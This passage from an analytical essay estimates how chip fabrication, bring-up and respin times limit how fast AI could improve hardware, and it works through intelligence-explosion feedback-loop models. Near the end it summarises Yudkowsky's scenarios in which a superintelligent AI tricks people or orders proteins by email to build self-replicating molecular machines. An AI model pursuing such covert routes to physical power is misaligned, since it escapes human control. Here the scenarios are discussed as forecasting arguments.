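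A process with 80 mask layers would therefore take 80 days at 1 day per layer, 120 days at 1.5, and 64 days at the speed of Leachman's best factories. These speeds date from 2017, but the estimated times still fit leading processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre process. *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* (Culpium) reports that fabrication and packaging at TSMC together take about four to six months. Cycle times are longest when a process is new, so AI chip teams that adopt one early wait longer than average.

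Before fabrication can start, a mask shop must make the first masks. An industry survey cited by Semiconductor Engineering found average turnaround times of 7 to 13 days per mask, depending on the process. The shop can make later masks while the factory works on the first layers, so mask making adds a week or two to the schedule. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Bring-up and diagnosis have no standard length, because engineers may find a wiring mistake in days but take months to find a rare fault.

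### Processing and waiting

Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) used a public simulation of a modern factory with more than 1,000 machines. Regular lots would have taken about 17 days without queuing, but they took 52 to 73 days under standard scheduling rules, so they spent between two thirds and three quarters of that time in queues.

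Even the 17 days include some waiting, because each wafer waits for the others in its lot before the lot moves on. Leachman said that a wafer may spend one minute under the scanner, the machine that projects the pattern, but its lot can take 45 minutes to pass through.

Queues form because chipmaking machines are expensive and owners keep them busy. FabTime (2018), a company that sells software for managing cycle times, gives an approximate formula for a single machine:

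total time ÷ processing time ≈ 1 + V × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the machine is in use, and V measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. If V is 1, a wafer lot at a machine that is busy half the time waits about as long as its processing takes. It waits 5.7 times as long at 85% use and 19 times as long at 95%. Most factories have several machines of each type, which shortens the queues, but waiting times still rise steeply as the machines approach full use.

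A factory could finish each chip much sooner if its machines were allowed to sit idle. In the 1970s, IBM built an experimental line for speed that turned bare wafers into testable memory chips in about 20 hours, including 14 hours of processing. Ordinary lines at the time took more than a month. But the chips were simple, with only four patterns, and the wafers were about 3 centimetres across.

### Priority lots

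Factories can already shorten production by treating a batch of wafers as a "hot lot", which goes to the front of each queue. In the simulation used by Tassel and colleagues, hot lots took about 1.4 times as long as they would have without queues, compared with three to four times for regular lots. An 80-layer chip normally takes 80 to 120 days. If a quarter to a third of that time is processing, the chip would take 20 to 40 days without queues and roughly 28 to 56 days as a hot lot.

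According to FabTime, factories often give first silicon the highest priority. For the most urgent lots, called hand-carry lots, staff may hold machines idle so that the wafers never wait. One factory did this for the first lot of an important new product. The lot was 14 days behind schedule but shipped early. FabTime recommends no more than one or two such lots in a factory at once, because they interfere with each other.

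Speeding up hot lots makes other customers' lots wait longer. By FabTime's formula, if machines are busy 85% of the time, regular lots wait about 9% longer when 10% of lots are hot and about 27% longer when 25% are. Both figures are lower bounds, since they ignore the machine time lost to extra setups and half-empty batches. *Trade-offs in cycle time management*, a simulation study, found that more hot lots made the cycle times of all other lots less predictable. FabTime says a common target is to keep hot lots to 5% of the wafers in progress. If AI greatly increased the number of new designs, they could not all have priority.

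For an AI chip company, paying for faster fabrication can cost far less than a delay. Digitimes reported in 2024 that Chinese customers were willing to pay TSMC 40% extra for its fastest service, and Fudzilla cites a JPMorgan report of customers paying up to double the normal price. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so doubling the price of a 25-wafer lot adds $500,000 to $750,000. Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay can cost an AI chip company billions. But Culpium notes that TSMC doesn't guarantee slots for the faster service.

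The table below estimates the time for one complete build-test cycle of an 80-layer chip. The times for bring-up and diagnosis are assumptions. The rushed packaging time comes from a maker of fairly simple chips, so an advanced package could take longer.

| Stage | Ordinary lot | Rushed test lot |
|---|---|---|
| First masks | 7–13 days | 7–13 days |
| Fabrication | 80–120 days | 28–56 days |
| Packaging and testing | 42 days | 21 days |
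| Bring-up and diagnosis | 14–60 days | 7–30 days |
| Total | about 5–8 months | about 2–4 months |

### Keeping half-finished wafers

A metal-only respin can save much of the fabrication time because the factory sets some wafers aside once their transistors are finished and later completes them with the corrected wiring. The chipmaker Pericom, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, said in 2013 that it could turn stored, partly processed wafers into specific products in as little as five weeks.

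The time saved depends on how deep the fault is. Each metal layer needs at least two masks, one for the wires and one for the vertical connections. Changing the top five metal layers requires repeating about ten mask layers, which takes 10 to 15 days at ordinary speed. If a chip has 15 metal layers and the fault is in the lowest, the factory has to repeat about 30 mask layers, which takes 30 to 45 days. A full respin takes 80 to 120 days.

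The company has to store the wafers before it knows where the fault is, and wafers that have already passed the faulty layer can't be used for the repair. The factory also can't pause at any step it likes, because some steps have to follow the previous one within a set time.

### Processing wafers one at a time

Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to begin mass production in 2027, makes the boldest claim for a faster factory. According to van Gerven, it promises a 50-day cycle time for 2-nanometre chips and 15 days for hot lots. Conventional factories run some steps in batches, such as heating many wafers together in a furnace. Wafers wait for the batch to fill, then arrive at the next machine together and queue. Rapidus wants to process every wafer individually. Slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus reproduce a simulation from 2000 in which single-wafer processing shortened cycle times, and cutting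 lots from 25 wafers to 13 shortened them further.

The 15-day promise is hard to judge. Lots in the simulated factory needed 17 to 25 days even without queues, so Rapidus would have to process each lot faster as well as cut the waiting. Smaller lots could help, because each wafer would wait for fewer others. Converge Digest (2025) reports that Rapidus had working 2-nanometre transistors 12 days after starting its first lot. That is encouraging, but engineers can test a transistor without most of a finished chip's wiring.

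Single-wafer processing also produces more information. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, engineers can adjust settings between wafers, and Rapidus feeds the results into AI models, which it says will help improve yield faster. But some machines finish fewer wafers per hour. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that this could make chips more expensive and even lengthen cycle times. Futurum says current tests will show whether Rapidus can meet its targets.

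### Printing without masks

An electron beam can draw a pattern directly on a wafer, which avoids the cost and delay of making masks. Mask shops already use electron beams to write masks. In 2017 the newest mask writer, with 262,144 beams, took about 10 hours per mask, compared with 30 hours for older machines. A scanner could print 2,750 wafers in those 10 hours.

If a similar machine could draw directly on a wafer at the same rate, one chip of the largest printable size would need 10 hours per layer, or about 33 days for 80 layers, which is longer than the one or two weeks saved by not making masks. A test chip with 1% of the area would need about 8 hours in total, so the method makes more sense for small experiments, or for a few layers that differ between versions. Mass production would still use masks, so testing the drawn chip wouldn't reveal any faults introduced by optical printing.

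### Sharing wafers and building several variants

Shared test wafers, or shuttles, mainly save money. *The Fab visualizations* traces the idea to a California Institute of Technology course in which Carver Mead combined eight student designs on one chip. Intel made the chip as a favour, and by January 1972 all eight designs had come back working. Tencent Technology's *“卷王”马斯克，一年要造10款芯片* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the cost of a mask set for a 3-nanometre process at $5–20 million. A 10-square-millimetre design takes up about 1/86 of the largest printable area, so its share of that cost would be roughly $60,000 to $230,000.

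Shared wafers take as long to make as any others, and a team that misses a run must wait for the next. Sharing saves time only indirectly, by making it affordable to test risky parts, such as a new analogue circuit, before the main tape-out. A processor as large as Jalapeño fills the whole printable area, so it can't share that area with other designs.

Building several variants at once can save rounds. Suppose engineers have eight possible fixes and don't know which one works. Trying them one at a time takes 4.5 rounds on average, or 18 months at four months per round, while building all eight together takes four months. Eight separate mask sets would cost $40–160 million at the 3-nanometre prices above, though variants that differ only in a few metal layers can share most of their masks. Experiments with process settings don't need new masks, because the factory can treat each wafer in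 a lot differently.

Building variants in parallel helps only with uncertainties the designer has already identified. Independent choices soon produce too many combinations to build, so the designer has to find ways to test each choice separately. One fault can also hide another. If a chip doesn't start, engineers can't learn much about how it would run its software. A superhuman designer would probably choose better variants and learn more from each one, so it would need fewer rounds, but each round would take just as long.

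### Which delays could AI reduce?

Physics and chemistry set the queue-free time. Growing films and heat-treating wafers take time, and the factory has to finish one layer before it starts the next. AI could discover faster recipes, but engineers would have to test them on real wafers and check their effects on later steps. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen (2026), an architect at Tenstorrent, writes that test-chip turnaround is starting to move from months towards days, but gives no data. A turnaround of a few days for a complete chip on an advanced process would be well below the queue-free times in the simulation.

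Most of the queueing happens because spare machines are expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that ten lithography machines costing $150 million each could support only about 15,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. To produce the same output with those machines busy only half the time, a factory would need about ten more, which would cost $1.5 billion for this type of machine alone. Today that is usually too much to pay for speed. If AI made each month of chip progress far more valuable, companies might build factories with spare capacity for test chips, which would require no scientific advance.

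The delays AI can reduce soonest are those caused by poor organisation. In the simulation by Tassel and colleagues, a learned scheduler cut the cycle time of regular lots by 15% to 26%. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) tested AI scheduling on a simulator built from real factory data. The AI scheduler raised output by up to 18% compared with processing lots in order of arrival. But taking the shortest job first raised output by 14%, and the margins of error overlap, so AI may add little to a good simple rule.

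Handovers between companies also take time. Elon Musk's planned Terafab, a chip factory for SpaceX and Tesla, is supposed to put design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing in one place. Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?* quotes Musk's promise of "an incredibly fast recursive loop for improving the chip design." According to Tencent Technology, the aim is to go from one version every two years now to ten a year.

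Ten versions a year leaves about 36 days for each. If every version had to wait for test results from the one before, fabrication, packaging and testing would have to fit into those 36 days, which is barely enough for fabrication as a hot lot. Terafab could instead start a new version every 36 days while earlier ones were still in the factory. With a 100-day cycle, test results from the first version would then arrive only in time for the fourth. Musk calls the schedule for the factory itself "very aggressive", and Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for volume production.

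### A few test chips or millions

Engineers need very few wafers to find out whether a design works. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds around 60 chips of the largest printable size, so a batch of 25 wafers contains about 1,500 chips. Even if only a tenth of them worked, the team would have 150 working samples. By contrast, producing a million working chips at a yield of 60% would take about 28,000 wafers, nearly two months of output from the ten-machine factory in SemiAnalysis's example.

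Shortening the cycle time delivers the first chips sooner, but doesn't by itself increase the number of chips a factory makes each month. A factory that starts 4,000 lots a month and has 12,000 in progress has a cycle time of three months. If better scheduling halved the number in progress, the cycle time would fall to six weeks, but the factory would still finish 4,000 lots a month.

Yield also takes time to improve. Futurum says the industry needs about a year after tape-out to reach commercial yields on advanced processes, compared with three to six months on older ones. Engineers must test each correction to the process on new wafers, so a faster factory would shorten the wait. Rapidus hopes to bring it back to three to six months.

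A company with a finished design also needs factory capacity. Culpium reports that TSMC's customers must commit to orders about six months before manufacturing starts, and that large allotments on its 2-nanometre process are nearly sold out for two years. An AI designer could have working samples within months and still wait much longer for enough chips to fill a data centre.

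## How fast could chips improve if AI did all the design work?

An AI that designed chips in days would still have to wait for the factory every time it built one. The time to a finished chip is roughly:

total time = design time + number of builds × (factory time + bring-up time)

Design time ends at tape-out and includes verification. Factory time covers mask-making, fabrication and packaging. Bring-up time here includes diagnosing faults and correcting them for the next build.

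### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, not a forecast. In the first row, a human team takes 18 months to design a chip and needs two builds of five months each. Each later row adds one improvement to the row before it.

| Case | Calculation | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human design, two builds | 18 + 2 × 5 | 28 months | – |
| AI designs the chip in two weeks | 0.5 + 2 × 5 | 10.5 months | 2.7 times |
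| The first build is also good enough | 0.5 + 1 × 5 | 5.5 months | 5.1 times |
| The build also takes half as long | 0.5 + 1 × 2.5 | 3 months | 9.3 times |

Verkor's figure for complex chips starts at eighteen months. Five months is quick for building an ordinary lot, and a rushed lot could plausibly take two and a half.

Once design takes two weeks, making it faster hardly helps. Even instant design would leave ten months of building and testing, so faster design alone can't make the whole cycle more than 2.8 times faster. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) predicts that autonomous AI will design chips tens to hundreds of times faster than teams that include people. The example already assumes a 36-fold speed-up in design, and raising that to a hundredfold would only cut the total from 10.5 months to 10.2.

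First-pass success becomes more valuable as design gets faster. Avoiding a second build lets a human team finish 1.2 times faster, in 23 months instead of 28, but lets an AI finish 1.9 times faster. The difference between the strong claim (the first build works) and the weak claim (a superhuman designer needs far fewer builds than people do) therefore matters more for an AI designer than it would for a human team.

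The example also assumes that AI speeds up verification as much as the rest of the design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates the time to produce a candidate design from the time to establish that it is acceptable. If AI did nine months of design work in a week but verification still took nine months, the total would be about 19 months, only 1.5 times faster than the human team. Wang warns that the speed-ups design software companies report for selected tasks don't show that the time to deliver a chip falls by as much.

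### How far would escapes have to fall?

The number of builds depends mainly on how many serious faults escape verification, where "serious" means bad enough to force a respin. Suppose a chip has many places where such a fault could escape, each escape is unlikely, and the faults are independent of one another. The chance p that a design has no serious escapes is then

p = exp(−L)

where L is the average number of serious escapes per design. A first-pass rate of 5%, as in the 2026 survey, gives an L of about 3.0. A rate of 90% gives about 0.105. To get from 5% to 90%, a designer would have to reduce serious escapes about 28-fold. Starting from the older rate of 30%, the reduction would be about 11-fold.

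The formula also makes the recent decline look less dramatic. An increase from 1.2 to 3.0 escapes per design would be enough to cause the success rate's fall to a sixth of its old level.

Teams need far fewer than the 20 builds they would average if every build had the same 5% chance of success, because they learn what to fix during bring-up and most of the design stays the same. Suppose each round of bring-up finds 80% of the remaining serious faults and the repairs introduce no new ones. A design expected to have 3.0 serious faults in its first build would then have 0.6 in its second and 0.12 in its third. The chance that the build is good enough would rise from 5% to 55% and then to 89%, and the team would need about 2.5 builds on average.

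The 80% is an assumption, but with 2024's first-pass rate of 14.4%, it implies that 53% of projects finished on their second build, close to the half that Schirrmeister seems to have meant. The next table applies the same assumption to other success rates, with two weeks of design and five months per build.

| First-pass success | Expected serious escapes | Reduction from the 5% case | Average builds | Average total time |
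|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | – | 2.5 | 13.2 months |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.5-fold | 2.0 | 10.4 months |
| 50% | 0.69 | 4.3-fold | 1.7 | 8.8 months |
| 90% | 0.105 | 28-fold | 1.1 | 6.1 months |
| 99% | 0.010 | about 300-fold | 1.01 | 5.6 months |

A 28-fold reduction in escapes would make the average project only about twice as fast. Raising first-pass success from 5% to 50% saves 4.4 months. Raising it from there to 90% saves another 2.7 months but requires a further 6.6-fold reduction in escapes. A designer could therefore fall well short of the strong claim and still get most of the time savings.

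Real faults are not independent, because an inexperienced team or an immature process can cause many faults in one chip, while a familiar design may have almost none. Suppose a tenth of projects average 0.7 serious escapes and the rest average 10. Overall first-pass success would again be about 5%, but a 28-fold reduction in escapes would raise it only to about 73%, because the hard projects would still often fail.

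The survey also counts planned respins and those caused by changed specifications, so L is closer to a count of reasons for a respin than of design mistakes. Fewer mistakes would not remove all of those reasons, but a company that trusted its AI might stop planning respins.

### Overlapping projects, parallel variants and workarounds

The formula describes a single chip, but a company can overlap its projects, as Terafab might. If a company taped out a chip every month and each took five months to build, it would tape out four more chips before testing the first.

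How much this delay matters depends on what the designers need to learn. They can test a better arrangement of arithmetic units in simulation and put it straight into the next chip. But if the first chip has an unexpected voltage problem, the next four may have it too.

AI could also compare many more designs before a company builds any of them. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) proposes training models on chipmakers' private knowledge and connecting them to a system that could assess thousands of candidate architectures a week. A company with such a system would probably tape out a better chip, but fabricating it would take as long as before.

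Building several variants of a chip raises the chance that at least one works. If each variant independently had a 5% chance of working, eight would give a 34% chance of at least one success, and 45 would give a 90% chance. But variants of one chip share most of their blocks, so a fault in a shared block would make them all fail.

Software workarounds can remove the need for a second build. If AI-written software could avoid 80% of the faults that would otherwise force a respin, the expected number still forcing one would fall from 3.0 to 0.6, and first-pass success would rise from 5% to 55%. Reaching 90% would require working around more than 96% of these faults. A company that makes chips for its own data centres can go further than one that sells them, because it controls all the software and can avoid using a faulty function, though it may lose some performance.

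With any of these methods, a company can get more or better chips each year, but it still waits about five months for the first test results.

### How much better would each chip be?

How fast chips improve depends on the gain per generation as well as the time each generation takes. SemiAnalysis estimated that the second version of OpenAI's Jalapeño would do about 25% more work per watt than the first. If every generation achieved that gain and started only when the last had finished, efficiency would rise by about 10% a year with the 28-month cycle, 29% with the 10.5-month cycle and 63% with the 5.5-month cycle. With the 3-month cycle, it would more than double each year.

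The 10% figure is too low for today's industry because companies overlap their projects and benefit from new manufacturing processes. Computing power per dollar has been improving by more than 30% a year, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers research organisation 80,000 Hours.

Gains of 25% per generation can't continue forever. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm. At that rate, this would take about 21 generations, or nearly ten years with the 5.5-month cycle and about five with the 3-month cycle. If each generation doubled performance instead, it would take only seven. Davidson and colleagues put the total room for improvement at about a million-fold if chips approach Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for an irreversible computation.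 Getting that far would require new kinds of chips, and probably many test builds to learn how to make them.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson and colleagues, compares three feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, better chips and better AI improve each other. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to train later AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

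| Loop | Main delay | Chance it sustains acceleration alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

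These chances are very rough estimates, and they assume that regulation and other human decisions don't slow progress. "Acceleration" here means that each step in AI capability takes less time than the last. A loop can speed up progress without meeting that standard.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain the 65% using a quantity r, the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does the research, because each doubling of chip performance provides enough extra AI labour for the next doubling to come sooner.

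Past data suggest that r is about 5 for chip hardware when all research inputs are counted. AI labour would replace only the thinking, an estimated 60% of the inputs, so r falls to about 3. Better chips let a company run more AI researchers and also train more capable ones, which might double r to 6. The estimate then drops to about 4 because easy improvements run out, and drops further because experts think the current technology is nearing its limits. Even so, r is expected to stay comfortably above 1.

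80,000 Hours cites figures that fit the starting point. Research effort on semiconductors rose 18-fold from 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold by 2011. That is almost five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. A productivity measure from the same study of past research gives about 2.5 doublings, so r depends a lot on how output is measured.

This history may not fully apply to AI, because engineers achieved those gains over forty years while building and measuring many generations of chips. The 60% adjustment for thinking treats these physical experiments as something AI can partly do without. If AI did decades of thinking with only a few builds, it would have far fewer measurements to learn from, and r could be much lower than the historical figure.

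Research may also become less productive when much of it is done in parallel. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide the most valuable research between them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual forecasting method infers the returns to research from historical growth rates. Those rates come from a period when research effort grew gradually, so they may not show what would happen if effort grew a hundredfold in a year.

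### How the wait limits acceleration

A high r means research pays off well, but r alone doesn't determine how long each round takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time. Generation times range from seconds for an AI that improves the software tools around it to decades for a successor to today's most advanced lithography. A new chip on an existing process falls in between.

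Ord discusses a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on chips and take two years to double chip speed. Running on the new chips, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the model predicts infinite speed.

That result depends on the time per generation shrinking to zero. If each generation takes at least 5.5 months, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 5.5 months, so after four years chips are 16 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. With a minimum of three months, they are 32 times as fast. Speed then doubles every 5.5 or 3 months, so it grows 4.5-fold or 16-fold each year. That is still very fast, but the example generously assumes that every build doubles chip speed.

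Ord proves that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, however large the gain from each generation. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the gains keep getting larger. Ord finds another path plausible, in which growth speeds up while AI shortens each generation, becomes exponential when generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off near some limit.

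Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar limit from a model of AI research. Let R be the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small improvements grow as they pass around the loop. However much research a company does, their growth rate can't exceed

ln(R) / τ

where τ is the delay before an improvement returns as greater research ability. With R at 2, an improvement can at best double every τ months. For a chip loop with the example's timings, that means every 5.5 months, or every 3 months with a single rushed build. Adding AI researchers would not raise this limit unless they also shortened the delay or strengthened the feedback.

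These calculations treat τ as the time to a finished chip, but making enough chips to matter takes longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a factory can start making a new design within weeks, but that it would take about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. They base the 12-month estimate on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled roughly every 12 months.

Suppose a new chip does twice as much work as the old one, and over the next year the industry makes as many new chips as it has old ones. At the end of the year, it has three times the computing power it started with, compared with twice as much if it had kept making the old chip. So doubling each chip's performance gives the industry only 50% more computing power after a year than the old design would have, and about 20% more after three months.

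A company could benefit sooner by putting the new chips where they help most. Davidson and colleagues note that a larger share could go to training the most advanced models, and that supplying this training would take less than 12 months. This would speed up AI research but leave fewer of the new chips for paying customers.

### Could AI make chip factories grow faster?

An engineer who develops AI for a chip factory has argued on an internet forum that even very capable AI would do little to speed up manufacturing. Industry forecasts had the capacity to make advanced chips growing by 14% a year. The engineer guessed that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise that rate to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years, even with capable humanoid robots. After three years, the world would have only about 8% to 11% more capacity than it would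 have had without the AI.

The argument rests on physical delays. New factories need lithography machines with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and only ASML makes the kind used for the most advanced chips. ASML depends on suppliers that grind optics and build other precision parts. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Yield improves only through tests on real wafers, since a change in one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later in ways that models don't predict. Robots would add little because advanced factories already move and process wafers automatically, and people mainly do repairs and maintenance.

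The engineer described the estimate as a guess. It is most reliable for the first few years, because orders for machines and buildings take time to fill no matter who places them. It is a weaker guide to how many chips a world with very capable AI could make after ten years.

It also concerns the number of wafers, not how much computing each one provides. If AI designed chips that were twice as efficient, the same wafers would provide twice the computing power without any new factories. The engineer treats better chip design as a separate way to get more computing power, so fast design iteration is compatible with slow factory growth.

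According to 80,000 Hours, the output of AI chips has been doubling about every year, compared with 14% growth in advanced capacity. Output has grown faster because AI companies can outbid makers of phones and laptops for existing wafers, and because each new generation of chips does more work. But if AI chips used a tenth of advanced wafers today and needed twice as many each year, they would need all of them in about four years. After that, chip design would matter more, because companies could no longer get many more wafers by taking them from other products.

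80,000 Hours thinks the evidence for a hardware loop is stronger than the evidence for a loop in algorithms alone. More chips run more AI workers and train better ones, whose earnings pay for still more chips. Companies would therefore probably spend heavily to remove the delays the engineer describes. Davidson and colleagues also expect these delays to shrink as AI improves. They cite fruit flies as evidence that much faster production is physically possible, since a fly population, including all its brains, can double in days. They concede that a general-purpose chip may take longer to make than a fly's brain.

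The engineer listed evidence that would count against the forecast, such as AI helping ASML triple its output within two years or simulations that predict yield without test wafers. Accurate yield simulation would also shorten the wait for a new chip design, because designers could correct for a process's weaknesses before building anything.

### Which takeoffs would have to wait for chips?

An intelligence explosion driven by software alone doesn't require new chips. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction. They calculate that if recent estimates of the returns to AI research held after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

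Chip supply could still matter indirectly, because AI researchers need computers for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can replace computing power. Their basic model suggests it can, but a second model, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI systems, suggests the two are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If the second model is right, a software explosion could stall until more or better chips arrived.

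The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). If AI began designing a chip on the first day, the 28-month cycle would not produce a finished chip in that time. The 10.5-month cycle would allow one finished generation, the 5.5-month cycle three, and the 3-month cycle six. The later generations would arrive too late for factories to make many of those chips.

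Most of the computing power in a takeoff that short would therefore come from chips people had already designed or ordered, though the total would still increase. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the same 18 months, assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing even if a laboratory pauses its research.

Chip cycles matter much more in a slower takeoff. 80,000 Hours describes one camp that expects a 3–12 month explosion in algorithms and another that expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5–20 years. Ten years would allow about 11 generations of the 10.5-month cycle or about 22 of the 5.5-month cycle. If each generation improved efficiency by 25% and the gains didn't run out, chips would become about 13 times as efficient with the longer cycle and about 130 times as efficient with the shorter one. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on the number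 of builds per chip.

Economic models can also produce explosive growth from a combination of feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with only 5% automation of research in other sectors, and growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. Ord's result is a reason for caution about the end of such a curve, because real growth can't become infinite while each round takes a minimum time. But growth could become very fast well before that limit mattered.

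*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three paths as fairly plausible, including a gradual one and a rapid one. On the gradual path, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration, so progress starts slowly and is limited by how fast new factories can be built, though faster chip design would help. On the rapid path, software improves at least a million-fold, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten hardware delays before they slow its progress.

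The number of builds each design needs probably matters most on the third, "bumpy" path, where software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, leaving very capable AI that needs better hardware to improve much further. Such an AI could design a new chip in days. Using existing factories, it would get about one chip generation a year if each design needed two five-month builds, or about two if its designs worked the first time.

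## Do the lessons from chips apply to other kinds of hardware?

The best-known arguments for the strong claim, that a superhuman designer's first build would work, are about molecular machines, not chips. Chip designers work from a foundry's measurements, and nobody has comparable measurements for a machine that assembles objects atom by atom. The chip record is therefore a guide to such machines only if a designer could do without those measurements.

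### How much can a designer infer from little data?

In 2008 the AI safety researcher Eziezer Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a short story that also makes an argument. Aliens send Earth a series of pictures, one every ten years, by making stars flicker. The humans in the story, who are smarter on average than real people, work out much of the aliens' physics from the first three pictures. Much later they read some of the aliens' research papers, do "simulated engineering in their simulated physics" and trick an alien into mixing some vials. The contents assemble into tiny machines that build better machines. It all takes three alien days, which the much faster humans experience as half a billion years.

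Yudkowsky argues that people use data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. But he accepts that one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

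The limit on each bit is less restrictive than it sounds. Suppose a new transistor has 20 unknown properties and a designer needs to know each to one part in a hundred. That takes 20 × log₂(100), or about 133 bits, roughly the size of 17 letters of text. In principle, a few well-chosen measurements could be enough. The limit on uncorrelated data is stricter. If no existing measurement depends on some property of the new transistor, somebody has to build the transistor and measure it, just as even the humans in the story needed the aliens' experiments to learn from.

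titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, calls the passage about the apple wrong, or at least misleading. One objection is that Newton's law of gravity takes far fewer symbols to write down than Einstein's equations, so three frames give little reason to look beyond it. On a forum, another reader thought that inferring physics from a single frame would be barely superhuman. The disagreement matters little for engineering, because an AI can look up the laws of physics that ordinary hardware obeys. It is much harder to use those laws to predict how a new device will behave.

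*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a similar scenario on Earth, in which an AI improves itself until it can predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. Soon it has molecular nanotechnology and much faster processors.

Some of those laboratories advertised a turnaround of 72 hours, so the first build doesn't strictly have to work in this scenario. Ten failed attempts would add 30 days of waiting, which is less than one pass through a chip factory. Finding out why each attempt failed would also take time, and that could be much longer than the waiting.

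### Designing machines before anyone can build them

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who first proposed molecular manufacturing, has a different argument for trusting designs that nobody has built. In *Protein design as a pathway to molecular manufacturing* (Drexler, 1981), he took the molecular machinery in living cells as evidence that people could engineer complex molecular machines. He also argued that a design engineer only needs some proteins that fold predictably, while a scientist may want to predict how any natural protein folds.

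Drexler still recommends designing ahead. *MSEP*, which announces software for designing and simulating molecular machines, predicts that barriers to building them will fall once AI becomes capable enough. The Foresight Institute cites Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer as sound designs that came too early. Babbage's computer needed more precisely machined parts than anyone could then make. But people remember these designs because they were sound, so the examples don't show how often untested designs are sound.

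In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) discuss the objection that a design doesn't speed development if nobody can build it. One benefit they see is that a detailed design lets others find its errors and look for ways around them. They also repeat an example from Drexler in which a molecular machine needs a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall, and engineers have ten plausible options for each.

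Suppose a machine has five parts with ten design options each, and each option independently has an even chance of working. The chance that every part has at least one working option is (1 − 1/2¹⁰)⁵, or 99.5%. If the designer picks one option per part in advance, the chance that all five work is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A designer can therefore be almost certain that a working machine is possible and still expect the first build to fail.

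The example supports the weak claim that far fewer builds are needed. The designer could build all 50 options at once, test them separately, and then assemble five that work. That takes two rounds, as long as somebody can make the parts and the five chosen work together.

### What calculation can replace

*“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (titotal, 2023) argues that advances in theory will not make experiments unnecessary. The equations of quantum mechanics are known, but they are far too hard to solve exactly for most materials, and the usable approximations become slow as the number of atoms grows.

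An exact solution has to account for every electron's interaction with every other. The smallest repeating unit of a salt crystal has 28 electrons. If a physicist represents space with only ten points in each direction, each electron has 10³ possible positions, and describing all 28 together takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

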